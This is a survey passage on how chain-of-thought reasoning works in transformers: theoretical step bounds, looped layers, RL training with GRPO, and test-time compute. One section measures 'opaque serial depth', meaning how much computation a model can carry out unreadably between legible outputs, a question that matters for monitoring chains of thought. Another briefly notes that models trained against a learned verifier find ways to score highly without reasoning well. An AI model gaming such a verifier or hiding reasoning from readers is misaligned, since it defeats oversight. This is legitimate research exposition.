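Proving that a certain number of steps is enough is easier than proving that fewer would fail. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers know few lower limits on the number of steps a problem needs. One follows from the argument about short chains, which implies that any problem outside TC0 needs a number of steps that grows faster than log n. For a million swaps, that leaves open whether the chain needs a few dozen tokens, a million, or something in between.

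In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each unit of attention looks at exactly one token. They proved that every problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve either needs no chain or needs one whose length grows in proportion to the input. The five-cup puzzle needs the long chain.

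The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a much shorter chain would work. Someone could then fix some of the swaps so that they capture the network's attention. Those swaps would determine every token in the chain, and therefore the answer, while many other swaps were still open. But changing even one open swap changes the final order of the cups, so the fixed swaps can't have determined the answer.

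Amiri and colleagues used the same method to show that multiplication and finding the median of a list also need chains whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. These limits don't rely on any unproved conjecture. But real attention spreads over many tokens, so a real transformer might need fewer steps. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, trained transformers could still tell whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones when the chain recorded only every third running result.

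He and colleagues conclude that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial problem into a few tokens. A lab can make reasoning cheaper by removing repetition and unnecessary steps from a chain, but once every remaining step depends on earlier ones, further cuts reduce accuracy.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

None of these proofs depends on what words mean. In one proof the tokens encode the state of a machine, and in another they encode the on-or-off values of gates. A model could track the cups just as well by giving each of their 120 possible orders its own arbitrary symbol. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or readable by people.

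A model can also repeat a computation without writing tokens. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a block of eight layers, repeated log₂ n times and followed by nine final layers, can answer yes-or-no questions about the cups for lists of any length. A list of a thousand swaps takes ten repetitions, equivalent to one pass through 89 layers. Their 2023 construction writes 1,001 tokens for the same list, with a full forward pass for each.

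They also proved that a looped transformer can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network, again with a logarithmic number of repetitions. This construction needs n³ blank tokens to work on for a network of n points, or a billion for a network of a thousand points. Looping can therefore greatly reduce waiting time without necessarily reducing computation.

Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, a network looped a logarithmic number of times cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, which a polynomial number of written steps can. But a designer can run the loop more often, or feed a hidden state back into the network where a token would normally go. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of such hidden steps is no better than a single pass. The number of repetitions must be able to grow with the problem,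 as the length of a chain of thought can.

The theorems show that hard serial problems need repeated computation, but they don't settle whether the intermediate results have to be words. Korbak and colleagues argue that long calculations must pass through written text. That is true of an ordinary transformer, but not of a network that can return results to its lower layers without writing them out, such as the trained looped models described later.

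### Measuring how much a model can do out of sight

Whether a model reasons in text or in hidden states affects how much of its work a reader could follow. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of dependent operations a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass.

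To measure depth, researchers break the network into elementary operations that take one or two numbers, and count each operation as a depth of 1. Adding many numbers requires relatively little depth because a circuit can add them in pairs, just as a transformer can combine swaps in pairs. Four numbers take two rounds of addition, and 1,024 take ten.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the network's total depth to 9.

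For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives depths from 4,490 for the smallest model in the paper to 11,662 for the largest. These figures are much higher than the 470 for Qwen3-235B mainly because that count treated each large operation as one step. The Gemma figures are upper limits, since a more efficient circuit might compute the same function with less depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest Gemma model.

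Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

layers × (4 × log₂ of the hidden state's length + log₂ of the text's length + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

A model with 100 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has an opaque serial depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. If it tracks a thousand swaps by writing out each arrangement, the calculation may be millions of operations deep, but the opaque depth is still 8,600. If it instead passes a hidden state back a thousand times without writing anything readable, the opaque depth is 8.6 million.

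According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Looping layers doesn't automatically increase depth, because running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the rate of ordinary transformers.

An advantage of the measure is that a company can calculate it before training a model. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the chain of thought to remain legible, but left this out because they worried that companies would train chains to look like clean English, which could make the chains less faithful. Another weakness is that depth measures how much serial computation a model has room for, which may be far more than it has learned to use. Redwood itself attributes the high figure for the open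 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, because most of the extra depth comes from operations that involve very little computation.

### Expressing a solution and learning it

Merrill and Sabharwal qualified their 2023 results by noting that training may never find a parameter setting that solves a problem, even when one exists. If no transformer of a given design can solve the problem, training won't help.

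In one of their tasks, He and colleagues combined rearrangements of four items, limited to those that an even number of swaps can produce, with counting around a five-hour clock. A shallow circuit can solve this task completely, but at a length of 128, networks trained without a chain of thought scored only 25%. They would get the same score by working out the part where order doesn't matter and guessing the rest.

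The gap was even wider in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The same team described a five-item puzzle to it in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With a full chain of thought, the model gave the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, it scored no more than 3% at any length. A large transformer has far more depth than four rotations require, so the theorems can't explain why the model failed on them without a chain. Much of the difficulty may have been finding the right entries in the prompt, which listed the effect of each rotation on all 60 orientations.

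Written steps can help even where, according to the theorems, they are unnecessary. Deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones is in TC0, but Amiri and colleagues note that transformers struggle to learn it on long lists without a chain of thought. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a network that answers at once has to be sensitive to every digit. A small change ruins any parameter settings that achieve this, and training rarely settles on them. If the model writes down a running answer, each step depends on only a few tokens and is much easier to learn.

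A model also has to learn to write useful steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a task in which a model must follow a chain of links. A single-layer transformer can solve it by writing out each link. But several procedures earn a high reward, from following the chain directly to taking long detours. Rewarding only correct final answers can lead the model to an efficient step-by-step method, depending on which problems are in the training data.

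## How reinforcement learning trains models to reason, and how much it adds

Labs also reward correct final answers when they train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The industry calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can verify each answer. On a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the answer key. On a programming problem, it runs the model's code against tests.

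*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains the advantages of grading answers with a program rather than a second model. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is much harder to fool. The drawback, which Barnett stressed, is that many valuable tasks have no answer that a program can easily check.

### One round of training

The model writes several attempts at one problem, which differ because the software picks each token partly by chance. The software then gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less probable. The adjusted model then attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats thousands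 of times.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, relies on a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. The second network takes a lot of memory, and its predictions are difficult to get right when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO drops it and uses the group's average as the standard. It gives attempt i a score called its advantage:

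Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically are from their average. Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1.

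If only the first attempt had been correct, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct attempt would get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

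To update the model, GRPO divides each attempt's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones, multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage, and adjusts the parameters to raise the total. It keeps the changes small by ignoring any further gain once the ratio leaves a set range, and by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. Comparing attempts at the same problem helps correct this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO strengthens a habit when it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and weakens it when the reverse is true. A detour that is equally common in both has no consistent effect on the score.

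### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero is a useful test of this method because the company added little else. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples because the company hypothesised that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The company prompted the model only to think first and then answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

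The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both results were well above the average for the students who sat the exam.

The chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek neither asked for nor rewarded longer reasoning. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek did affect the length indirectly when it doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at training step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped.

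According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero started from a model whose pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as many answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately. To rule out their influence, the company repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect came from copying earlier reasoning models.

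The starting model still mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. An early version scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the company blamed on the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning, now with the reward for keeping to one language, brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

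### Rewarding each step or only the result

A program that checks only the final answer also rewards a flawed argument that happens to reach the right number. Process supervision avoids this by scoring each step. As *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains, people mark which steps of a solution are correct, and a second model, called a verifier, learns to predict their marks.

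*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches directly. Because human marking was expensive, the team used a large verifier to supply the marks. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model, then trained new verifiers on the same solutions with different kinds of feedback. For every amount of training data, verifiers that learned from marks on each step did better than those that learned only whether the whole solution was right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts the advantage at about 8%.

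These experiments trained verifiers to judge finished solutions, which is easier than using a verifier's scores to train the model that writes them. DeepSeek tried rewarding each reasoning step during reinforcement learning and gave it up for three reasons. Defining what counts as one step is hard in general reasoning. Telling whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic marking was unreliable and human marking could not keep up with the volume. A model trained against a learned verifier also eventually finds ways to get high scores without reasoning well, and retraining the verifier to fix this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

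DeepSeek still thought step-by-step verifiers were useful for ranking several answers. It also tried a search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the company could not train a network to judge partial answers well enough.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) offers a reason why rewarding only final answers can still improve the reasoning behind them. It assumes that a sound chain of thought is more likely than an unsound one to end in the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for unsound ones. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group of attempts, sound chains get an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so training makes sound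 reasoning more common even though no one checks the steps. The effect weakens when unsound reasoning is more often right by luck, as on true-or-false questions, where poor reasoning is right about half the time.

### Whether training creates ability or draws it out

R1-Zero's scores might have risen because training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or because training made it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

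*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to separate the two. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might have a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model would average 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

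Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training helps a model find its good solutions more often but does not give it new ones.

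They contrasted this with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Their distilled model did much better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek also had more success with distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model it trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the AIME, while one of the same size it trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%.

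Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on about 64% of problems. The researchers had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model did better than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

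Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems a base model solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The pattern in programming was the same as in mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Other critics thought Yue and colleagues had tested models whose training stopped too early. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the 2025 ProRL project argued that much longer training could let models solve problems that the base model had failed even after many attempts. But longer runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which scores on programming contests suddenly collapsed. The team had to replace the reference copy and reset the optimiser, the software that adjusts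 the parameters, before training could continue.

### The evidence from 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured the effect of limiting how many tokens a model may write, which earlier comparisons had largely overlooked. An answer left unfinished at the limit scores zero. If a base model finishes 60% of its answers within the limit and gets 80% of those right, it scores 48%. If the trained version finishes 90% and still gets 80% of those right, it scores 72%, and the whole gain comes from finishing more answers within the limit.

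Yang compared 20 published models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters with the base models they were trained from. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Yang also took the problems on which the trained models had gained most clearly at the 4,000-token limit and gave the base models 64,000 tokens to solve them. The base models scored 80%, compared with the trained models' 68% at the original limit.

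When the base models had enough room to finish their answers, training did make them more accurate. But problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind, and only 3.5% were. One of the 20 models was a later version of ProRL, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers within the limit. All of the base models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so the study does not show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

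In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) began with a model of that kind, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain on its own, apparently because the trained model always started its careful solutions that way. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect as the substitutions later in the answers.

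A few choices at the right points can therefore redirect a whole solution, and the base model can carry out most of the steps that follow. But the trained model was better at making these choices. When the researchers used the base model's own first choice at the same points, they recovered much less of the gain.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Short training runs mostly improved the format of the model's answers, while longer ones also improved its reasoning modestly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs the model tended to produce but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

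The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create ability comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled all the data their model was trained on. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language with rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter. The reward depended on the final letter and on whether the steps were in the right format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the model's output limit of 256 tokens.

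At the two hardest levels, the base model failed every problem even with 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved many with 16. By checking every step, the researchers found that the trained model first became better at applying single rules, then began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". It reused these valid shortcuts on later problems. A comparison model that learned only by imitating its own successful attempts invented far more shortcuts that broke the rules.

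The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using problems that involved simplifying logic circuits. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned valid shortcuts that its earlier training had never demonstrated, including one that none of the practice problems required.

The result has two caveats. The hard problems were hard because the ordinary method did not fit within 256 tokens, so a higher token limit might have let the base model solve some of them that way. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. Models pretrained on few examples of several shortening steps in a row never learned to combine them reliably.

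Cai and colleagues tried to help models solve problems on which every attempt fails. They found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the new solution methods came from a teacher, this is better evidence for combining imitation with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

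On balance, the published experiments suggest that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but can also build new procedures from parts the model already has. It is unclear how often the leading models gain new procedures this way, because most published experiments use models with no more than 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek found that larger models gained much more from this training. The prime-number result that Astra helped to prove does not settle this question, because OpenAI had also improved its pretraining.

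Reliability matters a great deal in practice, even if the model already had the underlying ability before reinforcement learning. Someone who asks a model for a proof can't use the one correct attempt in 256 without a way to find it.

### How much comes from longer answers

A reasoning model has had extra training and writes much more before answering than its predecessor did. Only the extra writing adds to the cost of every answer.

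Nearly a year after OpenAI announced o1, Epoch AI estimated the combined effect by calculating how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It plotted the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against the computation used to pretrain them, fitted a curve, and read off the amount that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the total training computation. The range ran from almost no gain to a factor of 100.

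Epoch AI then tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users turn extended thinking off. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic's description made plausible but did not confirm. With thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about three from each.

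However, the model still wrote out steps with thinking turned off, and its answers were two to three times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the improvement that seemed to come from training could therefore have come from the extra text.

Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025. Using the same data, he estimated how well the reasoning model would score if it wrote only as many tokens as its predecessor. He counted its gain over the predecessor at that length as the benefit of training and attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers.

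| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hardest high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so they cost about 30 times as much. As in OpenAI's graphs for o1, each further gain required multiplying the number of tokens. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reasoning training requires extra spending every time the model is used. He had data for only one pair of models and relied on the same assumption about how the two were related.

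His calculation also can't fully separate the two sources, because longer answers are much less useful without the training. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek's R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Sixteen GPT-4o answers use more tokens than one R1 answer, but taking the most common of the 16 barely improved GPT-4o's score. R1 can build on its earlier work and correct it, whereas each GPT-4o attempt starts from scratch. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that much of what Ord attributed to longer answers depended on a skill learned in training.

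Training can also reduce the extra compute used per answer. Yang found that when developers trained models under a tight token limit, the models learned to finish within it. In Yang's own small training run, the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution fell by half, and accuracy did not drop on problems the model could finish before.

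## Which tasks gain from reasoning at length and which do not

Most of the training results so far come from mathematics and programming. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, the broadest early comparison with other kinds of task, appeared in September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers of three research conferences and found 110 that contained experiments comparing a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 such comparisons in total.

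A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Follow-up tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, but there were almost none on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

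In 2024, Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a question into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution, which an ordinary solver program did more accurately when given the models' plans. But the study tested models that were prompted to reason step by step and had not been trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1.

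### What changed with trained reasoning models

Developers now usually use an effort setting to control how much a model reasons, so newer studies can compare a little reasoning with a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and at least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group.

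Their main score measures consistency, as the probability that a model gives 16 correct answers, four to each of the four variants. A model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would score 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The table gives the average change in this score across 18 models, from low effort to their highest tested setting.

| Type of question | Gain from more thinking (percentage points) |
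|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Obeying strict constraints on the answer | 28.5 |
| Reordering or editing strings of text | 26.0 |
| Cause and effect, and hypotheticals | 18.3 |
| Commonsense and basic physics | 13.8 |
| Implied meaning and sarcasm | 10.7 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Following arrows and pointers in images | 2.0 |
| Counting objects in images | 1.9 |

Logic and symbol manipulation gain most, as they did in 2024. The gains on commonsense and implied meaning are new, and suggest that trained reasoning helps with a wider range of tasks than prompted reasoning did. But these new gains are uncertain because the two categories together contain only seven groups of questions, the test excludes questions that every model had answered correctly, and a score that requires 16 correct answers magnifies small differences in accuracy.

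Even at low effort, nearly every model gave at least one correct answer in nearly every group. More thinking mostly made the models more consistent, much as reinforcement learning seems to do.

### Text, images and the price of effort

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. The most common were misjudging a position or direction in a picture and miscounting objects. The models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on vision, at 84%, and their lowest on mathematics and algorithms, at 76%. The human figures cover the full set of candidate questions and the model figures a smaller set, so only the ranking of the subjects can be compared.

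The next table shows what six models gained from their highest effort setting. The scores again measure consistency, in per cent.

| Model | Thinking tokens per question, low → highest | All questions | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74.3 → 92.4 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63.1 → 80.5 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
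| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 86.8 → 85.8 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 70.2 → 68.9 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 65.5 → 73.7 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35.3 → 67.6 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |

Longer reasoning may have helped little on vision because a chain of thought can only work with what the model has already extracted from the picture. If the model misses a key partly hidden behind another, it can count the keys again and get the same wrong number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining about 20 points on vision. But using a better model usually helped more than using a longer chain. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort did better on vision than any other model at its highest effort setting.

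Raising the effort setting from low to the highest level helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 200 times as many thinking tokens and nearly doubled its score. Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many and showed no measurable improvement. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, Neon's thinking would cost about 0.8 cents per question at low effort and 9.9 cents at the highest. Companies count tokens differently, so these figures are better for comparing settings within one model than for comparing models.

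The first thinking tokens often help the most. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with thinking off, 36.6% with an average of 1,000 thinking tokens, and 44.7% with about 2,500 more.

Longer tasks show diminishing returns as well. On the computer-use tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the available credit with about 37,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 150,000 tokens for 48.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 54.2% with about 225,000. But Claude Opus was better than GPT-5.5 at finishing tasks completely, which may justify the extra cost for a customer who can't use partly finished work.

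### When more thinking makes answers worse

People do some tasks worse when they deliberate. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks where psychologists had observed this effect. In one, the model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. People tend to learn such patterns better when they don't try to put the rules into words. On this task o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, but chain of thought also clearly hurt performance on two of the other tasks. The effects on the remaining three were mixed.

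Later tests also found that the effect depends on the task. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant, because the model reconsidered an overly literal first reading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was right but further reasoning led to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and lower with it, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same with or without it.

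*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which a model's accuracy falls as it reasons for longer. In one type of task, the model has to count someone's pieces of fruit after being given irrelevant probabilities about the varieties. The longer some models reasoned, the more they tried to use the probabilities. The researchers counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Longer reasoning did not cause such a decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they had to design five new tasks to show the problem. The results show that the problem exists, but provide little evidence of how often it affects ordinary use.

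A more common problem is overthinking, in which a model keeps working after it has found the answer. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that on small puzzles that needed 1 to 15 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early in its chain of thought and then explored wrong ones.

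Long chains can also be a symptom of difficulty. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A hard question could cause both the switching and the error, so cutting the chain short would not necessarily help. Experiments that change the length are more informative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models could work out what other people believe, and found that capping thinking tokens reduced the harm from long deliberation.

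### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published their study in June 2025. They distrusted mathematics exams as a test of reasoning because models may have seen the problems in training and nobody can make an exam problem harder in small, controlled steps. They used four puzzles instead. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

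The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per sample, and used a program to check every move. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

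Two details suggest that the token limit was not the only cause of the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, well below the limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution for 13 discs exceeds the output limit at about 82,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran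 too few trials for a reliable estimate.

The other objection was that the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution.

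Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around 7 or 8 discs, and the first wrong move with 8 discs typically came at about move 40 of 255. Most models failed the River Crossing puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen had also noticed that accuracy collapsed before the models reached the token limit, and suggested that models misjudge how much space they have for output.

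Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested that explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at about 8 discs, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. But it solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The results therefore support one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing.

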